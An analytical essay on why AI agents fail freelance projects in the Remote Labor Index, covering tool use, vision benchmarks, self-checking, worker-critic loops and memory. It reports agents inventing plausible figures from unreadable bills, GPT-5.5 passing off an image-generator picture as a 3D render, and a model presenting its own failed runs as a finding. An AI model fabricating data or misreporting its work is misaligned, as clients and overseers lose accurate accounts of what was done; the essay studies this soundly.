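Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a rival explanation when commenting on the RLI in January 2026. He argued that agents can fail at real projects because they don't use the tools a human expert would. A designer makes a product rendering in 3D software with a visual interface, but a chatbot usually writes code to generate the object, since such systems are best at text and programming.

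Neubig co-wrote a study of this difference, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, again through Upwork, which gave them 48 human recordings. Four agents attempted every task: ChatGPT agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The RLI researchers also tested ChatGPT agent and Manus, and used OpenHands as their command-line scaffold.

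The recordings consisted of mouse clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Software grouped these into steps with a recognisable purpose, such as cleaning data or making slides, so that the researchers could compare how people and agents worked.

At this level, people and agents had 83.0% of their steps in common, almost always in the same order. They differed in how they carried out each step. People moved between programs such as Excel, PowerPoint and Figma, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, with a program-use rate of 93.8%. Agents' detailed steps matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who also used programming tools, but only 7.1% of the steps taken by people who did not. To design a company's landing page, for example, one version of OpenHands drew the page with a basic Python image library and the other wrote it in HTML.

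Agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two versions of OpenHands cost $0.94 and $2.39.

This is good evidence that agents tend to use code even for visual work, but weaker evidence that this tendency causes their failures, because the study did not compare the same agent with and without visual software. The study also lists limited vision as a separate problem. Agents often failed to pick out objects in realistic images such as scanned bills, and struggled with tasks that required aesthetic judgment.

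An example from Wang and colleagues suggests that an agent can fail a visual task because of its method rather than its vision. The agent had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet, but it failed to extract them and invented plausible numbers instead. When the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the job, it opened the bills one by one, read them and completed the task correctly, so its vision must already have been good enough for those bills. A single case cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason not to attribute every misread image to poor vision.

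The RLI comes closest to directly testing Neubig's explanation, because its researchers ran GPT-5 both through the command line and with computer use. If the lack of visual software were the main obstacle, computer use should have helped. Instead, GPT-5 completed two fewer projects with computer use, and its Elo scores were almost the same (431.6 with computer use, 436.7 through the command line). Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that computer use helped. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models could not yet take full advantage of computer-use environments.

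That conclusion does not fully rule out Neubig's explanation. Giving an agent a mouse does not make it competent with 3D software, just as it would not make a novice competent. The description of the computer-use scaffold also mentions no 3D modelling program, although an agent with a command line could try to install one.

The two explanations also overlap. To operate a graphical program, an agent has to find small buttons in a screenshot, click on the right pixel and notice what has changed. An agent with poor vision therefore has good reason to write code instead. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If Neubig is right, better programming tools could improve agents' visual work even if their perception of images stays the same. For work such as logo design, Wang and colleagues leave open whether developers should extend what agents can do with code or teach them to work more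 as people do.

### Vision in late 2026

The best models now answer most simple visual questions correctly, and researchers have to search for ones they still get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. About 58% of the questions include an image.

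The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The last two columns of the table use this strict measure.

| Model | Correct on a single try, all questions | Consistent on mathematical and rule-following questions | Consistent on vision questions |
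|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, but a second model from another company classified a similar share, 72%, as visual perception errors. The share depends partly on how many questions contain images, but wrong answers were also at least about twice as common on questions with an image as on questions without one.

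Many of the errors would be serious in a technical drawing. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which on a floor plan could be a missing door. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given. An agent that made this mistake with a client's sketch would draw an ordinary apartment instead of the one in the sketch.

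When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on vision questions. More reasoning is therefore unlikely to help an agent that has misread a client's drawing.

People showed the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on vision questions and their lowest on mathematical ones. A single person without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models now make fewer mistakes overall than one person. But the models make mistakes where a client would not expect any.

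The test is limited evidence about freelance work for two reasons. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the results show how models do on known weak spots rather than on everyday images. They also gave the models no tools, whereas an agent can enlarge an image or measure it with a program.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, from reading text to tracking objects, and models show consistent weaknesses on them. *StateSight* (2026) tests something closer to picturing an object, because models must reconstruct a spatial arrangement from an image before they can answer. The largest group of errors came from misreading the image or reconstructing it wrongly, rather than from the approach to reasoning. When a model seems unable to imagine an object,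 it may often have misperceived the object first.

Producing 3D objects is the hardest of the three abilities to assess. AA-3D, a leaderboard launched in October 2026, has models write code for interactive 3D scenes, and reviewers choose between two scenes without knowing which model made them. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Fable 5.2 ranked first on the 55 tasks, 67 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so reviewers would prefer its scene to Sonnet's about 60% of the time. The score compares models only with one another, not with human professionals. It also rewards attractive scenes built from a written request, which is closer to the Halloween advertisements than to the earbuds.

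Fable 5.2's results are evidence against blaming perception for most of the original failures. It ranked ninth of 18 models for consistency on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, yet its automation rate of 41.3% on the RLI is more than 16 times the best result from October 2025. Either a large share of the projects never required very reliable perception, or agents have learned to work around unreliable perception, for example by measuring an image with a program instead of judging it by eye.

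## Failure to check finished work

An agent that sees images poorly could still deliver good work if it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues blame many of the failures on agents' inability to do this, and their main examples are architecture, games and web pages. Noticing a mistake and correcting it are different abilities, and a worker may have only one of them. For example, someone who overlooks a fault may be able to repair it within minutes once the client points it out.

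### The checking loop

A professional usually goes through five steps before sending a file to a client:

1. Make the file, for example by exporting a web page or rendering a 3D model.
2. Open it in the right program, such as a browser for a web page.
3. Look at it, listen to it or use it, depending on the kind of work.
4. Compare it with the brief and the input files, one requirement at a time.
5. Correct what is wrong and go back to step 2, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

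An agent can fail at several points in this loop. It may take the lack of an error message to mean that the result is right, and never open the file. It may be unable to operate the software that displays the file. It may see the flaw but not recognise it as one. Or it may recognise the flaw but leave it, because it lacks the time or skill to fix it.

If the agents never opened their finished files, that would explain some of the crudest faults, such as the video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Veo 3, the video generator available to the command-line agents, makes clips of about eight seconds, so the agent may have submitted the result of one request. It could have checked the video's length with a single command, without watching it. Missing and corrupted files are just as easy to discover, and they were the only recorded faults in at least 39.6% of the deliverables that the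 researchers analysed. An agent with no vision could have found most of those problems by listing the contents of its folder and trying to open each file.

The available software made it harder to open some projects' files properly. Brand and Burnham point out that the original computer-use environment came with little relevant software installed. It ran on Linux, which Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 do not support, so agents had to use less capable alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Unlike a human designer, they could not check a Photoshop file in the program the client would use.

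Games pose a different difficulty because still images don't capture motion or sound. Screenshots are enough to check a settings menu, but in "Mega Merge" objects fall, bounce and combine between screenshots, and the client also wanted the merging sound to be gratifying. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety still listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that a skilled professional can do quickly but AI cannot do.

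### The World Happiness dashboard

The dashboard of World Happiness Report data is a good example because most of its faults were easy to see. The client wanted a web page where visitors could explore why some countries score higher than others. Pointing at or clicking a country on the map had to show its name and exact value, and a second chart beside or below the map had to highlight the selected country. All the numbers had to come from a spreadsheet the client supplied.

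Anyone who opens one of the faulty versions immediately sees the overlapping text and the wrong or missing legend colours. Missing countries are a little harder to spot because even a correct map has blanks. The client's spreadsheet came from the 2021 edition of the report, which ranked only 149 countries. To find the countries left out by mistake, the worker has to compare the map with the spreadsheet.

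Mismatched names are a common cause of such blanks. If the spreadsheet has "United States" and the map file has "United States of America", a program that looks for identical names leaves the country without a score. The program shows no error message, so an agent that takes the absence of errors as proof of success will deliver the map as it is.

An agent with poor vision could still have found these faults, because a program can test for each of them. The last row of the table is a requirement from the brief rather than a reported error, but it shows why a single screenshot may not be enough to check the work.

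| Possible fault | What a person would notice | What an agent could test with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Countries without data | A large country is grey | Which countries in the spreadsheet match none on the map |
| Overlapping text | Two labels are unreadable | Whether the areas that two labels occupy intersect |
| Wrong legend colours | A shade on the map is not in the legend | Whether the legend and the map use the same colour codes |
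| Map and chart not linked | Clicking on a country changes nothing | Whether a simulated click changes the chart |

However, these tests can find only the faults the agent thought to test for, while a person who opens the page also notices unexpected ones. Looking at the result is therefore still the better general method, and an agent with poor vision is at a greater disadvantage than the table suggests.

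Graham Neubig, who blamed agents' failures partly on their preference for code, also commented on the difficulty of checking: "Code is right or wrong, but visual design is very subjective." Some of the client's wishes were subjective, such as a design that fits the theme of happiness, but a legend in the wrong colours is plainly wrong. Someone has to look at the legend to find that error, whereas a program that crashes produces a message the agent can read.

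Testing whether an agent has checked its work is also hard. *DeskCraft* (2026), a collection of tasks for agents that use desktop software, includes a similar job in which the agent has to build a dashboard about a team's health, start a local preview and verify the page in a browser. The automatic scoring checks that the preview is open in the active tab and that the project contains the required files, page elements and basic layout code. An agent could apparently meet those conditions even if the page it opened was full of overlapping labels.

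### Telling an agent to look

The most obvious remedy is to tell the agent to check its work. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with one of the six agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an idea they took from early users of the model. They instructed it to verify the quality of intermediate and final outputs by taking screenshots of files, and to check any code for errors.

Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to inspect screenshots but completed only five projects, the same number as Grok 4, which had no such instruction. GPT-5 is a closer comparison because it used the same computer-use scaffold as Sonnet 4.5, and it completed two projects without the instruction. But if two equally good agents complete seven projects between them, chance alone will produce a split at least as uneven as five to two 45% of the time. The researchers did not run Sonnet 4.5 without the instruction, so their results don't show whether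 the instruction made a difference.

The result counts against the idea that agents merely forgot to check their work, at least for Sonnet 4.5. If forgetting had been the main problem, a reminder should have produced many more than five successes. However, Sonnet may not have followed the reminder. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often it took a screenshot of a finished file or whether it changed anything afterwards, though the session records would show both.

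The one-hour sessions may also have left agents too little time to check and fix their work. The apartment project needed at least nine bathroom renders, and if each took five minutes, a full set would take at least 45 minutes. An agent that then noticed a badly placed sink could not have moved it and rendered everything again before the session ended.

### A second agent as the critic

For its 2026 evaluations, the Center for AI Safety stopped relying on agents to review their own work because it had found that they were too optimistic about it and rarely looked at it critically. It now uses what it calls a worker-critic loop, in which one agent does the project and another reviews the result as a demanding client would, by opening files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The worker then revises the work until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out.

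The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improves results and lets agents use a larger budget to produce better work, but it doesn't say by how much. The critic was introduced alongside newer models, more software and much longer sessions, so the published results can't show how much of the rise to 15.8% it caused. To measure its effect, researchers would have to run the same model on the same projects with and without a critic, and let the agent without one spend the saved money on further work.

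A separate critic would plausibly help because it can start with only the brief and the files. An agent that reviews its own dashboard still has its earlier plans and statements in the context window, perhaps including a remark that the legend is finished. If the worker and the critic run on the same model, that model is able to recognise every fault the critic finds, so poor vision cannot be why the worker missed them. The Center for AI Safety does not say which model served as the critic, so this remains a possibility.

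Results from other kinds of work also suggest that agents can use criticism. In Upwork's index of more than 300 simple jobs, almost all priced below $500, agents working with people completed up to 70% more jobs than agents working alone. That figure is a maximum, and Upwork has an interest in this result because it earns its money from human freelancers. A 70% increase could also mean a rise from 20% to 34% of jobs. Still, an agent that could never fix its mistakes would gain little from having someone point them out, unless that person also fixed them.

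Claude Fable 5 appears to check its work more than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, at least when it writes software. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), it spent less of its budget searching and more validating, and it tended to catch problems while editing. It went through 3.8 rounds of edits, compared with 6.0 for Opus 4.8. On the RLI, Fable 5's automation rate was nearly twice that of Opus 4.8. Better checking may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 is also stronger in other ways, and an agent can run tests on software but not on a bathroom design.

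### An AI judge that accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent. The agent opened the AI's deliverable and the human reference in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. This experiment is the best available evidence on whether agents can recognise unacceptable work, because that was the evaluator's only job. Unlike this evaluator, an agent checking its own work has no finished human version to compare it with.

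The researchers calibrated the judge on four earlier agents by adjusting a single threshold until its acceptance rate for their deliverables was about the same as the human rate of 3.3%. Based on the rates on Scale AI's leaderboard, that is about 32 successes in 960 attempts. The researchers then applied the same threshold to two newer models that were not used in the calibration. The project counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

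| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Minimum number of wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 25 |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every deliverable that people had accepted. On that assumption, 28 of the judge's 43 acceptances for GPT-5.5 (65%) were wrong. If the judge rejected any that people had accepted, the share was higher.

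Those 28 mistakes are only 12% of the 225 GPT-5.5 deliverables that people had rejected, so the judge may have recognised nearly nine in ten of the bad ones. That rate would be respectable if good and bad work were equally common, but bad deliverables outnumbered good ones by fifteen to one, so the judge accepted more bad deliverables than there were good ones in total. An agent that used this judge to decide when a project was finished would usually be wrong when it declared success.

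The researchers chose the threshold so that the judge would accept about as many of the earlier agents' deliverables as people did, so the match is not evidence of accuracy. The judge may have accepted different deliverables than people did. The problem probably became apparent with newer models because their work looks better on the surface. A deliverable with an attractive picture and a hidden defect can pass a threshold that an older agent's crude drawing would fail.

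The judge nevertheless ranked the models much as people did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, although the comparison covers only a handful of models. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring what agents can do. Ranking models is easier than checking the one deliverable a client receives, because errors on individual projects can cancel out in a model's average.

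The Center for AI Safety attributes the overestimates to the judge's difficulty with professional software, and it considers computer use the agents' weakest skill. It compares the result with GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, where an automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The contrast would make sense if AI found documents easier to judge than 3D models, though a gap in agreement and an inflated acceptance rate are different measures.

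In the worker-critic loop, the worker stops as soon as the critic is satisfied, so a critic as lenient as this judge would often end the work too early. Fable 5 had the loop available and still failed on about 84% of the projects.

### The substituted bathroom picture

GPT-5.5's bathroom picture shows how a critic or a judge can go wrong. An image generator produced it in place of a render. Software calculates a render from a 3D model, so a render shows the room the model describes. A contractor who approved GPT-5.5's picture and then opened its malformed 3D model would find a different room.

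A checker can discover the substitution only by opening the 3D file and comparing its geometry with the picture. The Center for AI Safety thinks that a judge that cannot operate the software reliably will not do this. The 2026 setup included the worker-critic loop, so either the critic missed the substitution or it flagged the problem and the budget ran out. A critic that is better at judging pictures than geometry might even encourage such substitutions, because a new picture is the easiest way to pass its review.

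The Center for AI Safety calls the render "faked". That fits the files, but it is harder to say whether GPT-5.5 meant to mislead the client. Poor vision alone is an unlikely explanation, because if the agent had believed its 3D model was good, it could have rendered the model and delivered the result. Its use of an image generator suggests that it had noticed the model looked bad, or that it could not get a usable render at all. It may also have thought that any realistic picture counts as a render, which would be a gap in job know-how, or it may have understood the difference and concealed it.

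GPT-5.5's session record and final message to the client could show whether it misreported its work, but the Center for AI Safety published the two images without either record. If the agent described the picture as an illustration from an image generator, the work was inadequate but honest. It misreported its work if it noted that the 3D model was unusable and then presented the picture as a render.

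### Vision, judgment or misreporting

Nobody has measured how many of the checking failures come from weak vision, how many from poor judgment and how many from misreporting. Weak vision cannot explain the empty folders, and poor judgment persists in newer models even in tasks that don't require vision. For example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low in an experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then misinterpreted those failures and presented them as a key finding.

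Misreporting is the least certain of the three. The bathroom picture is one possible case. Another is the agent that invented plausible figures when it could not read the real ones from photographed bills, though that fault began with the failure to read them. An agent that cannot do part of a job and has been told not to ask questions can be honest and deliver incomplete work with an explanation, or it can fill the gap with something that looks right.

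A failure to check explains why a fault reached the client, but not how it arose. Some projects would still fail with better checking, since an agent might recognise that its earbuds model is poor and still be unable to build a better one.

Researchers could find out why an agent submits faulty work by asking it, before evaluators see the files, whether the deliverable meets the brief and what is wrong with it. If the agent lists the faults correctly, it either couldn't fix them or ran out of time. An agent that sincerely approves a bad deliverable is failing to recognise faults, and repeating the question with a written description of the files would show how much of that failure is due to poor vision. If the agent approves the deliverable even though its session record shows it noted the same fault earlier, it is misreporting.

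## Poor memory: within one project and from one project to the next

An agent that has forgotten part of the brief cannot check its work against that part, so poor memory may cause some failures to check. Hendrycks and Hausenloy both named memory as a main weakness, but they meant memory that lasts from one job to the next. An agent can also forget things during a job. The difference matters because evaluators judged each project separately, and an agent can do a job well without remembering earlier ones.

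### How an agent loses track of a project

A language model has no memory of its own previous step. The scaffold has to remind it each time, as follows:

1. The scaffold puts its standard instructions and the brief into the context window.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a command or a mouse click.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, perhaps an error message or a screenshot, to the record of the session.
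4. The scaffold sends the whole record back to the model, which chooses its next action.
5. When the record has nearly filled the context window, the scaffold has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary.

Developers call the last step compaction. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), its main weakness is that the model writing the summary has to predict what the agent will need later. The agent then has only the summary, so it cannot tell what is missing.

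Records grow quickly. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a coding model that used 8 million tokens and 154 turns on an average problem. According to the same paper, models get worse as the record grows, so an agent may overlook an instruction that is still in its context window.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can continue a task from a summary of its earlier work. They took 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and had a model shorten the record to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with summaries from the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

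Forgetting probably accounts for only part of that drop. An agent that has solved a task three times can still fail on the fourth attempt with its memory intact, and the step limit left little room for detours. The more useful result is the contrast between two kinds of work:

| Share of the run completed before the summary | Web research finished | Programming tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% |
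| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

An agent doing research keeps most of its findings in the context window, so the longer it works, the more it can lose. A programming agent's progress is saved in the files. Agents that resumed programming tasks three quarters of the way through, with neither the record of the earlier work nor a summary of it, still solved 71.9% of the tasks.

Most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index resemble programming in that the work is saved in files. An agent can reopen a half-finished 3D model whatever happens to its context window, but it can more easily lose track of the reasons for its choices. In the apartment project, for example, a file would show where the agent had put a wall, but not that it had taken the position from a photograph because the scanned plan was unclear.

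Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer jobs, such as rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied how full the context window could get before the scaffold summarised it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at reproducing research papers with the lowest limit, compared with about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

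The summaries lost some kinds of information much more often than others. In the program-rebuilding task, the first summary left out about one of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth left out nearly two, because each summary builds on the one before. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, in which the summaries left out 6.2% of the requirements for what to build but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work.

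It's unclear how much of this applies to the agents of October 2025, because Mazeika and colleagues do not report how often a context window filled up. Many sessions probably stayed well within the limit, since they were short and inexpensive. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 context management for more than a million tokens, but told it to keep its thoughts in the context window rather than write many notes to files. That is sensible until the window fills and the agent has no written copy to go back to.

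### The changing house

Of the faults the researchers describe, the house that looked different in each 3D view best fits poor memory. But if an image generator made the views, the agent may not have forgotten anything.

An image generator has no access to the agent's context window and keeps no record of earlier requests. Suppose an agent requests an image of a two-storey house with a grey roof and a green door, seen from the street, and then one of the same house seen from the garden. Both images can match their prompts and still show different houses, because the prompts don't specify the pitch of the roof, the spacing of the windows or the position of the chimney, and the generator has to make up those details each time.

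A larger context window would not solve this problem. The agent could send the first picture with the second request, which helps if the generator can infer the rest of the building from it. Rendering every view from one 3D model is more reliable because the file stores the positions of the windows, so neither an architect nor an agent has to remember them.

The agent's requests to the generator would show whether it had forgotten the design. If it described a grey roof in one request and a red roof in the next, it had. If its descriptions matched but the houses still differed, the problem was using a tool without memory for a job that requires consistency. Mazeika and colleagues did not publish the requests, but they noticed a link between inconsistencies and AI generation tools, which favours the second explanation.

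### The brewing game

Forgetting probably doesn't explain why the playable web game lacked its brewing theme. The brief, which the agent received at the start, specified the theme, and an agent needs to know the theme as soon as it draws the first object. At that point the record of the session is still short, so a summary is unlikely to have replaced it.

Even if the scaffold did summarise the session early on, the summary probably kept the theme. A theme is a requirement for what to build, and summaries usually kept such requirements in the sessions Salle and colleagues examined. Still, a theme is easier to lose than most requirements of this kind. An agent can recover it from its own files if it has already drawn hops and barrels, but not if it started with plain coloured shapes.

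Other explanations seem more likely. The agent may have concentrated on making the game run and treated the theme as decoration to add later, or it may have drawn generic objects because they were easier. In either case, the agent had access to the theme throughout but did not act on it or compare the finished game with the brief.

To help tell these possibilities apart, someone could ask the agent, before the session ends, what theme the client wanted. If it answers "brewing", it remembered the instruction but ignored it. If it cannot answer, the researchers could look in the record for the point where the instruction disappeared.

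A critic's review would help in both cases, so any benefit from the 2026 worker-critic loop may come partly from reminding the worker of the brief, and not only from better judgment of the finished work.

### Success and the length of the job

If agents fail because they forget, they should do worse on longer jobs, which involve more decisions to keep track of and more summaries. For illustration, suppose an agent has a 2% risk of forgetting something essential for each hour the job would take a professional. It would then complete 96% of two-hour jobs without forgetting anything essential (0.98²), 79% of jobs of the median length of 11.5 hours, and 36% of fifty-hour jobs.

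In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety compared agents' success rates with the time that human professionals had needed for the jobs, and found that success was flat or rose slightly as the jobs got longer. Other researchers describe an agent's programming ability by its time horizon, the length of human task it can reliably complete. The Center concluded that it could not describe agents this way for these jobs, because many other things determine whether an agent succeeds. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

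This is evidence against the simple explanation that long jobs fail because agents have poor memory. For several reasons, though, it does not show that agents remember well.

The hours a person spends on a job are a poor measure of how much an agent has to remember to do it. An illustrator may spend forty hours on drawings that an agent requests from an image generator in ten steps, while a short piece of music may require the agent to go back over the recording dozens of times and so remember more.

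Long and short projects also involve different kinds of work. If long projects more often involve art or code that agents do well, this could hide a decline in performance on longer projects within each kind. The Center for AI Safety does not break down the comparison by kind of work, such as architecture or animation.

The data are also limited. Professionals reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and times are available for only about 200 of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5, the best of the agents tested that summer, succeeded on 38 of the 240. If we divided the projects with known times into four equal groups, each would have about 50 projects and eight successes, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. The agents of October 2025 had so few successes that we would learn almost nothing about them from the same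 comparison.

The number of summaries is a more direct measure of the strain on an agent's memory. Salle and colleagues grouped their runs by this number and found no relationship with the score for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though some GPT-5.4 runs had 16 or more summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about the eighth summary onwards. Forgetting during a job is therefore a weakness of some models, but newer ones can apparently manage long jobs when progress is stored in files.

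### What the study could show about memory between projects

Without a way to store memories, an agent starts its 240th project with the same model and standard instructions as its first, so the order of the projects doesn't affect its work.

Unlike the agents, the human professionals had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and they presumably remembered some of what clients had complained about. But memories of earlier projects can explain little of the gap between the humans and the agents, because such memories were of little use under the study's design.

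Every project was a single commission. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the brief and input files contained everything needed to complete it. They avoided categories that consist mostly of open-ended, long-term roles. They also replaced real company names and logos with invented ones, so an agent could not have recognised a returning client.

Hausenloy identifies a real limitation in retaining feedback, but agents in the study received no feedback to retain. With a memory, an agent could have kept only what it worked out for itself, such as how to export a 3D model without an error. That might have helped, but the agent might also have kept bad habits. An agent that judged its own work as leniently as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge could have stored mostly unacceptable work as good examples.

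Defenders of the memory explanation can reply that testing agents on single projects is a limitation of the study. Lasting jobs require remembering earlier work, so an agent that couldn't do this could not hold one, however well it did on single projects. That is a good argument about whether AI can replace an employee, but it doesn't explain why an agent failed at a single project such as drawing a floor plan from a sketch.

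*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows why such jobs require memory. Its 451 questions test whether an agent can become an "experienced colleague". They cover customised websites, including an online shop's administration pages and an office service portal. To answer, an agent has to know things like where a certain setting is, which steps a routine task requires, or which error keeps coming back. Without the history of earlier work on these sites, the best model tested answered 14.1% correctly. General knowledge is little help because the answers are specific to each site.

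### How agents store memories in 2026

By 2026, many agents came with a way to keep information between sessions. The simplest is a file of notes. The Batch's *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that Nous Research released in February 2026. It keeps one file for the user's preferences and another for working methods and lessons learned, and the scaffold adds both to the prompt. Before saving a note, the agent checks whether it is too vague or already recorded. If a file would exceed its length limit, the agent merges related entries. It can also write instruction files for tasks it has completed.

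Notes that are always in the prompt have to be short. For larger collections, agents use retrieval, which means searching a store and loading only what seems relevant. Hermes Agent can search its past conversations this way. Mem0, a separate memory program, does much of the work automatically:

1. After a task, a model reads the conversation and extracts facts worth keeping.
2. Mem0 stores them, and may update older entries.
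3. When a new task begins, it searches the store with the text of that task.
4. The scaffold places the best matches in the context window before the agent starts.

The result depends on guessing what will be worth knowing later and which old entry resembles the new task in ways that matter. Two clients may request floor plans in the same words but need different units.

Developers can avoid the first guess by keeping complete records of past work, but these can be too large for a model to read at once. The longer histories that Wu and colleagues used run to 115 million tokens, more than a hundred times what fits in a one-million-token window. They therefore also tried storing the records as ordinary files and having a coding agent search them. The agent answered 69.3% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for the strongest ordinary retrieval method. A version with added instructions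 and search tools reached 72.5%. However, the plain coding agent was slow, taking about three minutes per question.

A model can fail even when it has the right memory. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tested a model on tasks from the same collection. Giving it a stored memory that contained the answer raised its accuracy from 11.5% to only 46.0%.

### Whether stored memories improve the work

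An agent's ability to answer questions about the past matters only if it helps the agent complete tasks. Several groups have therefore tested the same agent with and without stored memories and counted how often it completed new tasks.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tested three memory systems with an agent running GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as it worked through 500 software repairs in an order that roughly followed real development. Two systems built up memories as the agent worked, and the third supplied a fixed library of lessons from other programmers' repairs. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired each repair with earlier tasks from the same software project, some closely related and some not. It reports separate results for 133 repairs that the agent had usually failed.

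Two other papers tested agents in settings where the same kinds of task recur. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) used simulated household chores. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) used robot tasks in changing layouts. It started with an agent based on GPT-6 Astra that already had a task memory, and added a working memory of lessons.

| Comparison | Tasks | Without the added memory | With it |
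|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 500 software repairs | 73.0% | 72.7% to 73.4% |
| *MemDev-Bench* | 133 difficult software repairs | 35.3% | 35.3% to 42.6% |
| *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* | 134 household chores, smaller model | 72.4% | 20.1% with raw records, 81.3% with adapted ones |
| *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* | 19 robot tasks, average score | 84.5 | 94.7 |

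The software repairs in the first row most resemble the freelance projects, because each comes with a description of the problem and the files needed to solve it. Memory made no detectable difference on these repairs, and the 95% confidence intervals make a gain of more than about 1.5 points unlikely. The most expensive memory system nearly quadrupled the cost of each attempt.

To find out why, Xu and colleagues had a model trace what happened to each memory that reached the agent. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the memories in a delivery were irrelevant to the task, depending on the system. The agent also ignored more than half of the relevant ones. In the 714 cases where it did act on a memory, doing so helped 421 times and hurt 16 times, and most of the other cases were unclear. Some memories were therefore useful, but the systems seldom delivered them when the agent would use them.

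*VibeMemBench* (2026) offers similar evidence. It kept only the 111 programming tasks for which its researchers had already found a helpful past experience. When they gave that experience directly to five other models, four improved by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, although gains this small could be due to chance. When existing memory systems had to find useful experience in the same history, eleven of twelve combinations of model and system did no better than the same model without memory.

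The gains on difficult repairs in *MemDev-Bench* are more encouraging, but memory also caused failures. On tasks that the agent had solved three times without memory, the researchers found 115 failed attempts in which a memory visibly misled it. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program. It tended to follow the memory without checking whether it suited the new task. A freelance agent could make the same mistake by drawing a European client's floor plan in feet and inches because the last client had wanted them.

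Giving an agent raw records of past work does not always help. In *MemDev-Bench*, the records cut the number of steps by about a third and slightly raised success on the difficult repairs. In the household chores, they lowered the smaller model's success rate by more than 50 percentage points and a larger version's from 87.3% to 69.4%. Rewriting the old records to suit the new chore raised the larger model's success rate to 93.3%.

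Memory helped most where tasks recurred. The robot agent's lessons also raised its success rate in a second set of tasks from 40.8% to 66.1%. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), agents worked through a long series of tasks for each of four users, with 720 scored attempts under each condition. Memories drawn from past failures and successes significantly improved the accuracy of their answers. Memories of failures were more useful for finding the right tools, while memories of successes let agents finish in fewer turns.

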